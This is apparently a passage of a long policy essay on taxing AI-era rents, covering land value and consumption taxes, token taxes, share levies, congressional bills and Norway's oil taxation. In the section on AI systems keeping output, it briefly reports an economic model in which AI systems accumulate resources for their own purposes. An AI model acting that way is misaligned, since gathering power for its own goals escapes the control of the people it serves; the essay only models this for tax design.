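| 100% | 55 | 5 |
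| 900% | 19 | 9 |

In every row, the owner has the same reason to invest, because the tax will be just as high next year. In practice, a 900% tax would drive people to buy goods illegally or to do more at home, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Once the consumption tax reaches its practical limit, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on the normal return to capital. That limit is probably well above current American rates, since they calculate that a 37.5% consumption tax could replace all American taxes.

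Like a land tax, a new consumption tax takes part of what people already own, including pensioners' savings. If it raised prices by 25%, $500,000 saved out of taxed wages would buy only what $400,000 bought before. This loss is harder to see than a land tax because nobody gets a bill for it.

### Land and machines in one model

Korinek and Lockwood extend their model to include a fixed factor, such as land:

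Y = A·K^γ·F^(1−γ)

Here K is the quantity of machines, F is the quantity of land and A is productivity. Machine owners receive a share γ of income and landowners receive the rest, so if γ is 0.9, landowners get 10%. This is the fixed-land model with σ equal to 1, so land's share stays constant.

With no wages, a consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to a tax on land rents plus a one-off tax on existing machines, both at τ/(1 + τ). A 25% consumption tax takes 20 cents of each dollar of rent when the landowner spends it. A land tax can take 85 cents, even if the landowner saves the money, but it does not tax existing wealth in machines and shares. The consumption tax would also collect a fifth of whatever shareholders spent out of the $35 trillion they have gained since 2022.

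If the only aim is revenue, a consumption tax is clearly better than a land tax. Americans spend about two-thirds of their income on consumption. With GDP at roughly $32 trillion, each 1% of consumption tax would raise about $210 billion, almost exactly as much as the further 1% land tax on the cautious estimate. To raise as much as taking 85% of all land rent, a consumption tax would need to be about 4% on the cautious estimate, or 12% on the high one.

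A land tax is still useful alongside a consumption tax because VAT usually leaves out the benefit that homeowners get from living in their own homes. A billionaire who owns a home on the best plot in San Francisco pays no VAT for enjoying the location, but would pay a land tax on it. If the consumption tax has reached its limit, Korinek and Lockwood would raise the land tax until owning more land is no longer associated with being better off. That could happen at a rate well below 100% if many landowners are not rich.

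They also consider a government that cannot tell land from machines and has to tax both at the same rate. Because part of the tax falls on land, the government should set a higher rate than it would for machines alone. The tax would still discourage investment, so valuing land separately is worth some effort.

### When AI systems keep the output

A consumption tax raises no revenue from output that no person consumes. Korinek and Lockwood describe two ways this could become a serious problem. A few owners of AI companies might have more wealth than they could ever spend, and reinvest nearly all of it, or AI systems might accumulate resources for their own purposes.

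They model the extreme case, in which an AI entity owns all the capital. Each year it spends some of its resources on its own goals, and the government taxes the rest at a rate τ. People live entirely on the revenue, and whatever remains becomes next year's capital. A higher tax gives people more now but slows growth. The best rate in the simplest version is

τ = 1 − β

where β is the value people put on well-being a year from now relative to well-being today. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a tree while it is still growing.

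Suppose the entity starts with 100 units of capital and has 120 a year later, after its own spending. A 4% tax takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2, while an 11% tax takes 13.2 and leaves 106.8. People would receive almost three times as much in the first year under the higher tax, but from the fifteenth year on, they would receive more each year under the lower one. Because the tax applies to the entire stock of capital, even the 4% rate takes about a quarter of the year's gain.

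The result that only patience matters comes from a convenient assumption about how quickly people tire of extra consumption. With a more realistic assumption, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11% for capital that grows by 20% a year, because people who will be much richer later have less reason to put off consumption. So 4% is a rough benchmark. A bigger problem is that the model assumes the government can still collect taxes from whoever controls the whole economy.

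A land tax would also work in this second stage, because the owner of a site owes it whether or not anyone consumes the profits. An AI company that reinvested everything would still pay tax on the land under its data centres and solar farms. But if most income came from machines, a land tax could only supplement the tax on AI capital.

### Who pays, and what changes

The next table applies this reasoning to the main proposals. AI companies measure and bill usage in tokens, which are small pieces of text.

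| Levy | Who probably pays | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on households | People who use AI | Buying AI rather than other things | Run a free model at home |
| Token tax on businesses | Firms that use AI, then their customers | Using AI in production, even where it is the cheaper method | Build models in-house or buy them abroad |
| Compute tax | Owners of data centres, then their customers | Building computing capacity | Build in another country |
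| Digital services tax | Mostly customers in the country that levies it | Buying digital services | Bundle AI with untaxed products |
| Profits tax that spares the normal return | Shareholders in very profitable companies | Little, if losses earn refunds | Book profits in a low-tax country |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders in companies that signed one | Little, if it applies only to enormous profits | Refuse to sign |
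| Land value tax | Whoever owns land when the government announces it | Very little | Dispute the valuation |

The second column is less certain than the others because, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, a company that owes a tax may pass it on to consumers, business customers or smaller firms. AI companies that compete hard and earn little more than a normal return have to pass on nearly all of it. A monopoly already charges the most profitable price, so it would probably absorb part of the tax.

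*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens as a percentage of the customer's bill. Korinek and Lockwood support such a tax for households but would exempt businesses, as VAT does. Suppose a hospital can have a batch of scans read by AI for $95 or by a person for $100. A 10% tax raises the AI's price to $104.50, so the hospital hires the person, and reading the scans uses $5 more in resources. The exemption reduces revenue, though, because AI companies' sales to other businesses go untaxed.

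Mark Cuban, the American investor, suggested a federal charge per token instead. Wossnig reports that the writer Dave Friedman objected because AI companies decide what counts as a token and because prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens would add 10% to a price of $10 but 2,000% to a price of 5 cents. These are good objections to a fixed charge, but a percentage tax avoids them, because a company that counted half as many tokens at twice the price would owe the same amount.

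Friedman's other objection, that the tax would help foreign AI companies, depends on where the tax is collected. If the government taxes domestic providers, customers can switch to foreign ones. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* instead proposes collecting the tax in the country where people use the tokens, which would also give countries without an AI industry some revenue. People could still avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it without buying tokens.

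A digital services tax also falls on sales within a country, wherever the seller is based. Wossnig finds that countries which import AI need either this kind of tax or one on licence fees paid abroad. In the simulation, foreign owners of AI earn a rent worth about an eighth of the importing country's output, and taxes on corporate profits, robots and compute collect little of it. Wossnig groups token taxes with these, but a percentage tax on tokens that foreign companies sell in the country is almost the same as a digital services tax. Either would give a country such as the Philippines some revenue from its purchases of AI, which its land tax may not provide.

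### Taxing only unusual profits

A profits tax that exempts the normal return is the closest of these taxes to a land tax in principle. A cash-flow tax, for example, lets companies deduct the full cost of an investment at once but not the interest on their debts. Suppose the rate is 50% and a company invests $100. The government in effect pays $50 of that and later takes half of what comes back. If the project returns $105, investors get $52.50 for their $50, so they still earn 5%. If it returns $150, the government gets $75 for its $50. Because the government bears the same share of the cost as it takes of the returns, a project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing.

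This works only if the government shares the losses. Suppose ten companies each spend $10 billion on a different approach to AI. Nine fail, and the tenth ends up worth $120 billion. The winner seems to have made $110 billion, but the ten companies together have made only $20 billion. A 50% windfall tax on the winner would take $55 billion and leave investors as a group with $65 billion for the $100 billion they put in. Investors who expected that would not have invested. The cash-flow tax would instead refund $50 billion of the spending and collect $60 billion from the winner. The government would net $10 billion, half of the companies' combined profit.

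Most of the winner's gain is therefore a quasi-rent, which rewards an earlier risk and looks like economic rent only in hindsight. Land rent does not have this problem, because nobody took a risk to create the ground. A cash-flow tax would also cost the government money at first. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, so for now they would receive refunds.

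A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits, for instance by giving away half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. The best time to ask for the promise is before anyone knows which company will win, because investors would hardly mind sharing profits that are still a remote prospect. But because those profits are remote, the clause would raise nothing for years. The companies least willing to share could refuse to sign, and one that had signed might later try to move its profits to an affiliate that had not.

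### What the levies would raise today

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). A 5% tax on that would raise $2.5 billion, or about $9 per American adult, while the moderate land tax would raise $760 per adult by the cautious estimate. For a 5% tax to raise as much as the land tax, AI companies would need about $4.1 trillion in taxable sales, more than 80 times OpenAI's revenue.

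Removing tax breaks would raise more than the 5% tax on OpenAI. Ramzanali cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, 30 times what the OpenAI tax would raise. Not all of those breaks relate to AI, and some exempt the normal return on investment from tax, an exemption Korinek and Lockwood would want to keep.

A tax on the value of AI companies would also raise more than a tax on their sales. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. If it had to issue new shares equal to 2.5% of its value to the public every year, the first batch would be worth about $44 billion, or $162 per adult. This is much more than a sales tax would raise because share prices reflect profits that investors expect decades from now. But the government would get cash only by selling the shares or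 waiting for dividends, and the shares would lose value if AI profits fell short of expectations. After 28 yearly issues of 2.5%, the original shareholders would own half the company.

### Altman's tax on companies and land

Altman (2021) proposed such a tax on all large companies and joined it to a land tax. Companies above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute both to every adult. At the time, American companies were worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. Altman assumed that both would double within ten years and that the tax would lower their value by 15%:

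($50 trillion + $30 trillion) × 2 × 0.85 × 2.5% = $3.4 trillion a year

Divided among 250 million adults, that is $13,600, which Altman gave as about $13,500.

Just over half of the ten years have passed. To be on track to double, companies should have reached about $72 trillion by mid-2026, and American households alone owned $74 trillion of shares in June. That figure is only a rough check, because it includes some foreign companies and leaves out foreigners' holdings of American ones. Still, share prices seem to be at least on schedule. Land should have reached about $42 trillion by the end of 2025. The cautious estimate is $34 trillion and the high one is $60 trillion, so we can't tell whether land has kept up.

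The 15% fall in value is harder to defend. By the price formula, a new 2.5% tax lowers land prices by only 15% if a year's rent before tax is about 14% of the price. The cautious estimate of that share is 4%, which means prices would fall by 38%. If companies pay out 3% of their value each year, shares would fall by about 45%, because buyers would know that their stake would shrink. A 15% fall would be roughly right if full automation pushed interest rates to 20%, but then land and shares would also be worth much less for a given income.

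| | Altman's forecast for 2031 | Today's values, 15% fall | Today's values, full capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies before the tax | $100 trillion | $74 trillion | $74 trillion |
| Land before the tax | $60 trillion | $34 trillion | $34 trillion |
| Both after the tax | $136 trillion | $92 trillion | $61 trillion |
| Yearly revenue | $3.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Per adult | $13,600 | $8,500 | $5,700 |

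In the last column, existing property taxes would also raise about $130 billion less. Even so, $5,700 a year for every adult is a lot of money, and about two-thirds of it would come from companies.

Unlike the land tax, the tax on companies discourages investment. If a new factory earns a normal return of 5%, a 2.5% tax on its value takes half of that return, and investors will build fewer factories. Altman saw part of the problem, noting that companies would have a reason to pay money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. The proposal would phase the tax in and reach the full 2.5% only after GDP had grown by 50%. This would reduce the losses of existing owners, but it wouldn't restore the return on new factories.

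### From a yearly tax to a gift of shares

Altman's later proposals are much smaller. *OpenAI提议向美国政府提供5%股权，以争取政策支持* (每日经济新闻, 2026) reports that Altman first raised the idea of a public stake in AI companies with Donald Trump in early 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI called in a policy paper for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. By July, Altman was offering the government 5% of OpenAI if other AI companies gave similar stakes, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI запропонувала пожертвувати 5% своїх акцій суверенному фонду добробуту США* (Сизов, 2026). The talks were at an early stage, and Congress would probably have to approve any deal.

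Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, puts OpenAI's value in June at $850 billion. A 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or a one-time $157 per adult. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each adult would get about $8 a year. The 2021 plan would have collected as much from OpenAI in two years and continued after that, and it would also have taxed every other large company and all private land. However, a gift of existing shares does not discourage new investment. It may also win the donors political goodwill, which was reportedly one of its aims.

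### Taxes that leave automation unchanged

So far, a tax has counted as good if it changes nobody's decisions. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue for a tax that is meant to change them, because firms will otherwise automate too much. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, and other firms bear most of the lost sales.

In a numerical example of their model, seven firms have 100 jobs each. A worker costs $100 a day, and AI can do the same job for $30. Fitting AI into the business costs almost nothing for the easiest job and $100 a day for the hardest. A laid-off worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere, and so loses $70 a day. The worker would have spent half of that on the seven firms' products, so each layoff reduces their combined sales by $35 a day, or $5 per firm.

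A firm therefore gains $65 from replacing one more worker, before the cost of integrating the AI, and automates 65 jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35 jobs. Each would then gain about $610 a day from automation instead of about $160. No firm will hold back on its own, because it would still lose sales when the other six laid people off.

A tax on profits does not help. At a rate of 30%, it takes 30% of the saving from the 65th job, but it also reduces the after-tax cost of fitting the AI in by 30%, so the firm still breaks even on that job. A universal basic income doesn't change the decision either, because it raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. Payments only to laid-off workers help somewhat, since they reduce the lost sales. The complete remedy in the model is a tax of $30 on each automated job,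 equal to the sales that the other six firms lose.

A land tax would also fail this test. A firm would owe the same tax on its site whether people or computers worked there, so a land tax that funded a basic income would not change how much firms automate. Korinek and Lockwood find taxes on rent attractive for this very reason.

The claim about incentives is sound as long as firms can deduct the cost of automation, but the claim that everyone loses from automation is weaker. In the basic model, the firms produce as much as before, so when demand falls, their prices fall. People who still buy their products gain from the lower prices, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only wages and profits. They also assume at first that the firms' owners spend none of their profits on these products. They show that the problem shrinks but usually remains when owners spend some of their profits this way.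 The argument for slowing automation is therefore strongest where laid-off workers take a long time to find new jobs.

Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz on taxing machines that replace labour, so that inventors develop tools that help workers instead. Such a tax stops working once human labour has lost most of its value, because there is little left to protect.

### Bills in Congress

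The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August 2026, is partly meant to save jobs in this way. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The token-based tax would be higher only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue, so it would mainly affect companies that give AI away or use a lot of it themselves.

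The tax is far too small to change many decisions about automation. In the example of the seven firms, 3% of the cost of AI is 90 cents a day per job, while the tax needed in the model is $30. The tax would also raise the price of AI that helps people do their work, not just AI that replaces them. Under the bill, a company that uses an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs would owe the tax itself, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Tax officials would then have to work out why a company employs fewer people than it used to.

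The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. OpenAI's share would be about $1.5 billion at the lowest rate, enough to pay 25,000 people $60,000 a year. If AI companies' sales grew to $1 trillion, a 3% tax would pay for 500,000 such jobs, in a labour force of about 170 million. Higher rates would pay for more jobs, but the plan still looks small compared with the mass unemployment its sponsors fear. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

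Other politicians have suggested taxing other things. Senator Elizabeth Warren favours a tax on the energy that data centres use, which is in effect a compute tax. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue, with higher rates for larger revenues. Some people in the industry have also suggested taxes. Wossnig reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has floated a 3% levy on revenue from the use of AI models, and that Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo has proposed adding 10% to token charges.

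Senator Bernie Sanders wants to tax ownership instead. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. The fund could pay out 5% of its value each year. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that would be about $44 billion a year, the same amount Altman's 2.5% tax would raise in its first year.

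In theory, a one-off tax on existing wealth does not discourage investment if it comes as a surprise and nobody expects another. Korinek and Lockwood doubt that a government could credibly promise not to repeat the tax, and the Sanders bill contains no such promise. A start-up would owe half its shares as soon as its receipts passed $200 million. Companies that had already paid would also have to match any later share issue, so if one sold a million new shares to raise money, it would have to give the government another million for free. Both rules would make it harder to finance new AI companies.

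It is also unclear where the fund would get its cash. The bill doesn't allow payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) suggests a far larger payment than the fund could make soon. If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would need about $65 trillion to give $1,000 a month to adults alone, not much less than the value of all the shares that American households own.

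## Deciding which other assets to tax like land

A land tax can recur every year without deterring investment, unlike the share levy in the Sanders bill. Some followers of Henry George think the same is true of taxes on other assets, including radio frequencies and the text used to train AI models.

The test for such a claim is whether there would be less of the asset, either immediately or after investors adjust, if the government took most of the income from it. The supply of city plots would not change in either case. An electrician might work fewer hours as soon as the tax began. The owner of a power station would keep it running as long as sales covered fuel and wages, but nobody would build another. Korinek and Lockwood rely on the result that taxing a fixed factor distorts nothing, which holds for the plot but not for the power station.

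| Asset | Less of it at once? | Less of it later? | Suitable charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | No | Hardly | Auction or yearly fee |
| Orbital slots | No | Hardly | Yearly fee, by international agreement |
| Mineral deposits | Little, if costs are deductible | Fewer discoveries, unless the state shares the cost | Cash-flow tax |
| Hydropower sites | No | Fewer dams, unless the state shares the cost | Cash-flow tax |
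| Grid connections | No | Fewer new lines, if the tax hits their builders | Auction, with the proceeds spent on the grid |
| Data-centre sites with power | No | The land stays, but owners prepare fewer sites | Land tax that exempts equipment |
| Chips | Little | Fewer factories | Profits tax that spares the normal return |
| Unique datasets | No | Less collecting and labelling | Depends on why the data exist |
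| Patents | No | Fewer inventions | Profits tax that spares the normal return |
| Market dominance | Little | Fewer risky start-ups | The same, plus competition policy |

Spectrum is closest to land, since two phone companies cannot use the same frequencies in the same place without interference. Governments already collect much of the rent by auctioning licences. In 2021, American phone companies bid about $81 billion for a single band. A heavy new tax on those licences would make the companies pay twice, and bidders would offer less at the next auction.

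Norway faced this problem when it began taxing salmon farms in 2023. Amundsen (2024) explains in *Rent Taxes on Natural Resources in Norway* that farms generally get no deduction for their licences, because the state used to give them away. But they get a 40% deduction, spread over four years, for capacity they bought from the state in 2018 and 2020.

### Income that only looks like rent

Suppose a power station has to earn an average of $100 million a year above its running costs to give investors a normal return. Electricity is plentiful in half of all years, when the station earns $40 million, and scarce in the other half, when it earns $160 million. The extra $60 million in a scarce year is what the economist Alfred Marshall called a quasi-rent, because it makes up for the shortfall in a plentiful year. The table shows what happens if the government takes 85% of earnings above $100 million.

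| | Plentiful year | Scarce year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $40 million | $160 million | $100 million |
| 85% windfall tax | $40 million | $109 million | $74.5 million |

Investors who expect the tax will not build another station, so the next shortage will be worse. They may expect it even without such a law, because they have seen governments tax windfalls before. The AI boom has produced several shortages of this kind.

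### Electricity capacity in the eastern United States

PJM runs the power grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds auctions in which power stations promise to be available during a future year. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices:

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
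| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A station that PJM counts as 500 megawatts of reliable capacity receives about $59 million for 2028/29, compared with $5 million for 2024/25. Price caps kept the last three prices from going higher.

New construction has barely responded. In the July 2026 auction, new stations and upgrades came to 525 megawatts, or 0.4% of the total, down from 774 megawatts in the previous auction. Existing stations provided most of the increase in supply, partly because PJM now credits them with more reliable capacity. According to PJM (2026), the region is still 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability standard, and large data centres keep adding to demand. At 525 megawatts a year, closing the gap would take 13 years even if demand stopped growing.

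The region has places to build. A year earlier, PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 megawatts of approved but unfinished projects, and blamed permits, supply chains and changing project economics. The auctions also gave builders little time. PJM normally holds them more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one only 23 months before. The slow response so far is therefore weak evidence that the shortage will last ten years.

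S&P Global's *Grid operator PJM juggles reforms as power auction results hit price cap* (2026) reports that prices rose as high as the rules allowed and still did not attract enough generation. PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment, and a windfall tax on power stations would do the same. There is a reasonable case for a short-lived cap, since customers gain little from paying more for stations that nobody can finish in time, but a cap does harm if builders expect it to stay. PJM has begun to arrange contracts of ten years or more between data centres and new power stations, which would partly protect builders against that risk.

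### Memory chips and sites with power

The memory-chip profits that pushed up house prices in Dongtan are also largely quasi-rent. Memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 because AI servers need a lot of memory and a new factory takes years to build. But in 2023, after a glut, SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. A government that taxed the good years heavily and ignored the bad ones would discourage companies from building new factories.

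Land with a grid connection is harder to classify. Suppose a data-centre developer can buy 100 acres of farmland for $2 million but must wait three years for power. If operating during those three years would earn $10 million a year above a normal return, an otherwise identical site with power is worth about $27 million more. Developers have been paying large premiums for such sites, but they negotiate most of these deals privately, so the prices are harder to track than PJM's. If the wait fell to one year, the premium in the example would drop below $10 million.

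A land tax would fall on this premium, since it is part of what buyers pay for the site. Taxing it is harmless if the site merely happened to be near a power line. But if the owner paid for a substation, part of the premium is a return on that investment, and the tax should exempt that part.

In *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) expect the lasting profits from AI to go to whoever controls the bottlenecks. They list grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and gallium, a metal of which China refines about 99%. But companies can build refineries and factories for turbines and transformers, so high profits there should attract competitors. The same article reports that the five largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and are expected to invest about 75% more in 2026, a very fast response for any industry.

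Shortages caused by restrictions on building could last longer. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, notes that politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have called for a halt to new data centres. If they succeeded, the owners of existing data centres would collect a rent much like the one San Francisco's building rules give to homeowners. Ending the halt would remove that rent, while a tax would only transfer it to the government.

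### Norway's oil and waterfalls

Norway has taxed natural rents heavily for decades without driving investors away. The *Henry George Lecture at St. Johns University* (Vedum, 2024), given by Norway's finance minister at the time, traces the policy to George's Norwegian readers. In 1906, foreigners owned three-quarters of the waterfalls developed for industry, and politicians inspired by George fought to bring them under national control. This gave Norway a model to follow when it found oil in 1969.

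Oil companies pay the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax of 71.8%. They deduct the company tax before calculating the special tax, so the combined rate is

22% + 71.8% × (1 − 0.22) = 78%

The special tax is a cash-flow tax. According to Norskpetroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, companies deduct investments immediately, and the state refunds the tax value of any loss the following year. If a company with no other income spends $100 million on a dry well, it gets about $72 million back.

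These refunds answer the objection that nobody will search for oil if the government takes what they find. Suppose each well costs $100 million to drill, and one in four strikes oil worth $500 million after production costs. Leaving the company tax aside, the average well earns $125 million, a profit of $25 million. With the special tax, the company bears $28 million of the cost and keeps $35 million of the average return, so it still makes $7 million. If the government taxed the finds but refunded nothing, the company would lose $65 million on the average well.

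Around 40 oil companies take part in Norwegian production, according to Amundsen, so a 78% rate has not driven the industry out of the North Sea. But the government has not always trusted the tax to be neutral. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, it temporarily let companies deduct 124% of their investments from the special tax base, which amounted to a subsidy.

The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* forecasts that the state will receive 686 billion kroner (about $75 billion) from petroleum this year. The tax brings in only part of this. In Norskpetroleum's estimates for 2025 (*The government's revenues*), about 42% of the state's petroleum revenue came from its own stakes in oil fields and dividends from Equinor, the oil company it controls. A country that copied the tax but not the ownership would collect much less.

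The money goes into a fund worth $2.2 trillion, according to Marine Link's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026), or about $390,000 for each resident. Governments may spend an average of about 3% of the fund a year, which is its expected return after inflation. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026* (2026) puts this year's spending at 579 billion kroner, roughly $11,000 per resident. This spending pays for public services rather than cash dividends. Ynetnews' *The hidden cost of prosperity* describes a book by the Norwegian critic Bech Holte, who argues that the easy money has led to wasteful projects, though some economists dispute the book's figures.

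Hydropower is taxed at a total rate of 67% but raises far less, with the special tax on power bringing in less than 25 billion kroner every year up to 2021. Public bodies own about 90% of generating capacity, so much of the tax moves money from towns and counties to the state. Before Norway opened its electricity market in the 1990s, many of these public owners gave the rent to local residents as cheap power. Power stations now sell at market prices, so if data centres bid up electricity prices, the state automatically collects much of the extra rent.

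### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays part of its oil money directly to residents. Leahey, in *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource*, reports that the Alaska Permanent Fund, created in 1976, paid each resident $1,702 in 2024. The fund's main source of money is royalties, although Leahey says a tax on extracted oil finances it. The state owns much of the oil-bearing land and usually charges companies an eighth of the value of what they extract there. The state constitution sends at least a quarter of these royalties to the fund.

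A royalty is simpler than Norway's tax but can leave oil in the ground. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $65 to produce. A royalty of one-eighth of the price takes $8.75, more than the $5 profit, so the company does not produce the barrel. Norway's tax takes 78% of the profit and leaves the company $1.10. Norway abandoned its royalties in 2005.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on overall employment, although the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. The size of the payment is not guaranteed. Since 2016, politicians have set it each year instead of following the old formula, and it comes out of the same money that funds schools and other services. In 2025 it fell to $1,000.

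### Treating AI like oil

Aksel Sterri, co-founder of the Norwegian think tank Langsikt, wants to extend Norway's tradition to AI. Doucet reports that Sterri calls for an explicitly Georgist framework for understanding the AI era. Langsikt has also written ten commandments for AI, modelled on the ten that guided Norwegian oil policy from 1971. ANE's *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026) justifies them on the grounds that data and AI are a new resource which, like oil, could create enormous value but also change power and work in ways that are hard to reverse.

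Vedum's lecture makes a similar comparison with the railways of George's time. Vedum says that AI companies should earn an appropriate return on their knowledge, capital and risk, but that some of the value should go back to society because the companies also profit from everyone's data and from "our common human history". The lecture doesn't specify how to do this.

Norway's method of sharing costs as well as profits would suit AI, where most projects may fail. So would its habit of introducing taxes early. It began taxing wind-power rents at 25% in 2024, when few wind farms were profitable enough to pay, because the government thought introducing the tax would be harder once the industry had matured. But Norway can tax oil companies at 78% because the oil is under Norwegian waters, whereas an AI company can train its models elsewhere. Norway also could not tax the profits that American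 companies earn at home.

Norway already owns part of those companies through its oil fund, which by 2024 held about 1.5% of all listed shares in the world. Haraldsen (2026), in *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, proposes using some of the fund's money for AI within Norway. This might build a local industry, but it would replace a small stake in every likely winner with a large investment in a few Norwegian projects.

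### Charging for data

Several recent proposals treat training data as the natural resource. According to Prospect, Sanders justifies the bill for a 50% public stake this way, arguing that AI rests on the work of the world's creators. Henry George School of Social Science's *The 2026 Winners* (2026) lists essays on the "data corpus" and the "digital commons" among the prizewinners.

*AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (Vincent, 2026) suggests the most developed version, a "presumptive commons-rent tax". The government would presume that a certain share of the rent from a powerful model, say half, comes from data that humanity produced in common. If the model earned $10 billion of rent a year, the tax would apply to $5 billion. If the company could show that it had licensed half of the data behind the model's abilities, the tax would apply to $2.5 billion. Independent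 auditors would check the evidence, and companies with more capable models would have to provide more of it.

Vincent expects the objection that this is a tax on intelligence, and replies that the tax falls only on capability a company cannot explain. A company that paid for all its data would owe almost nothing. The starting figure of $10 billion is difficult to calculate because someone first has to separate rent from the reward for earlier risks, which is the hardest part of taxing AI profits.

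Leahey would instead tax each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, as if it were a barrel of oil. The rate would start at millionths or billionths of a penny, and Leahey expects tens or hundreds of millions of dollars from each large model, but those rates would raise far less. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, the tax on a model with a trillion parameters would be $10,000. Raising even $10 million from that model would take a rate a thousand times higher. Companies could also avoid much of the tax by training smaller models for longer.

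*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma et al., 2026) proposes measuring how much of each product's value comes from labour, AI, robots, data and other capital. One method it suggests is the Shapley value, which gives each input the average of what it adds across every order in which the inputs could be combined. Suppose a model worth $100 needs both data and computing, and neither is worth anything alone. Each gets $50. If an accountant splits computing into chips and electricity, both essential, data's share falls to about $33, although the model hasn't changed. A tax based on these shares would therefore depend heavily on how officials listed the inputs.

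### Copying data and building computers

The best reply to these proposals is that data can be copied and more compute can be built. Someone who occupies a city plot keeps everyone else off it, which is why George thought the owner owed the community something. Training a model on Wikipedia does not use it up, and rival companies can train on the same articles. Competition should then pass most of the value of public text to customers through better or cheaper models. If one company still makes exceptional profits, they must come from something its rivals lack, such as better engineers, more chips or private data. A charge for public text would in effect be a tax on making models.

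Supporters of a data charge can fairly answer that no tax can reduce the amount people wrote in the past, but the charge could still reduce the number of models that companies train on that writing. New writing is different, because sites may publish less if people read AI answers drawn from them instead of visiting. That is a good reason to pay writers for new work, which Vincent's exemption for licensed data would encourage companies to do, but paying them treats data as something people produce rather than as land.

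Unique datasets are a better candidate. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary on the Georgist website Progress.org, quotes the two economists as listing such datasets alongside unimproved land and spectrum rights. Records of how hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot accumulate as a by-product of running it, so a tax on their value might not reduce them much. But a heavy tax on medical scans that a company paid doctors to label would discourage companies from labeling more. Even for chatbot records, making the company share them with rivals, with privacy safeguards, might do more good than a tax, since many companies could use the same records at once.

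Compute fails the test more clearly, because high prices lead companies to build more of it and a tax would slow them down. But companies cannot build another river for a hydropower station or create more land beside an existing power line. Governments can already tax the rent from both without deciding how much of an AI model's value came from its data.

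## Valuing land and bringing the tax in

Officials can levy a land tax without valuing AI models, but they have to value every site as if nothing stood on it, even though most sites are sold with a building.

### Separating a house from its site

Suppose a 20-year-old house on 7,500 square feet of land sells for $600,000. An empty plot 100 metres away recently sold for $44 a square foot, which would make the land worth $330,000. The tax authority could also subtract the value of the building from the sale price. A new house of this kind costs $400,000 to build. If the house has lost 1% of that each year, it is now worth $320,000, leaving $280,000 for the land.

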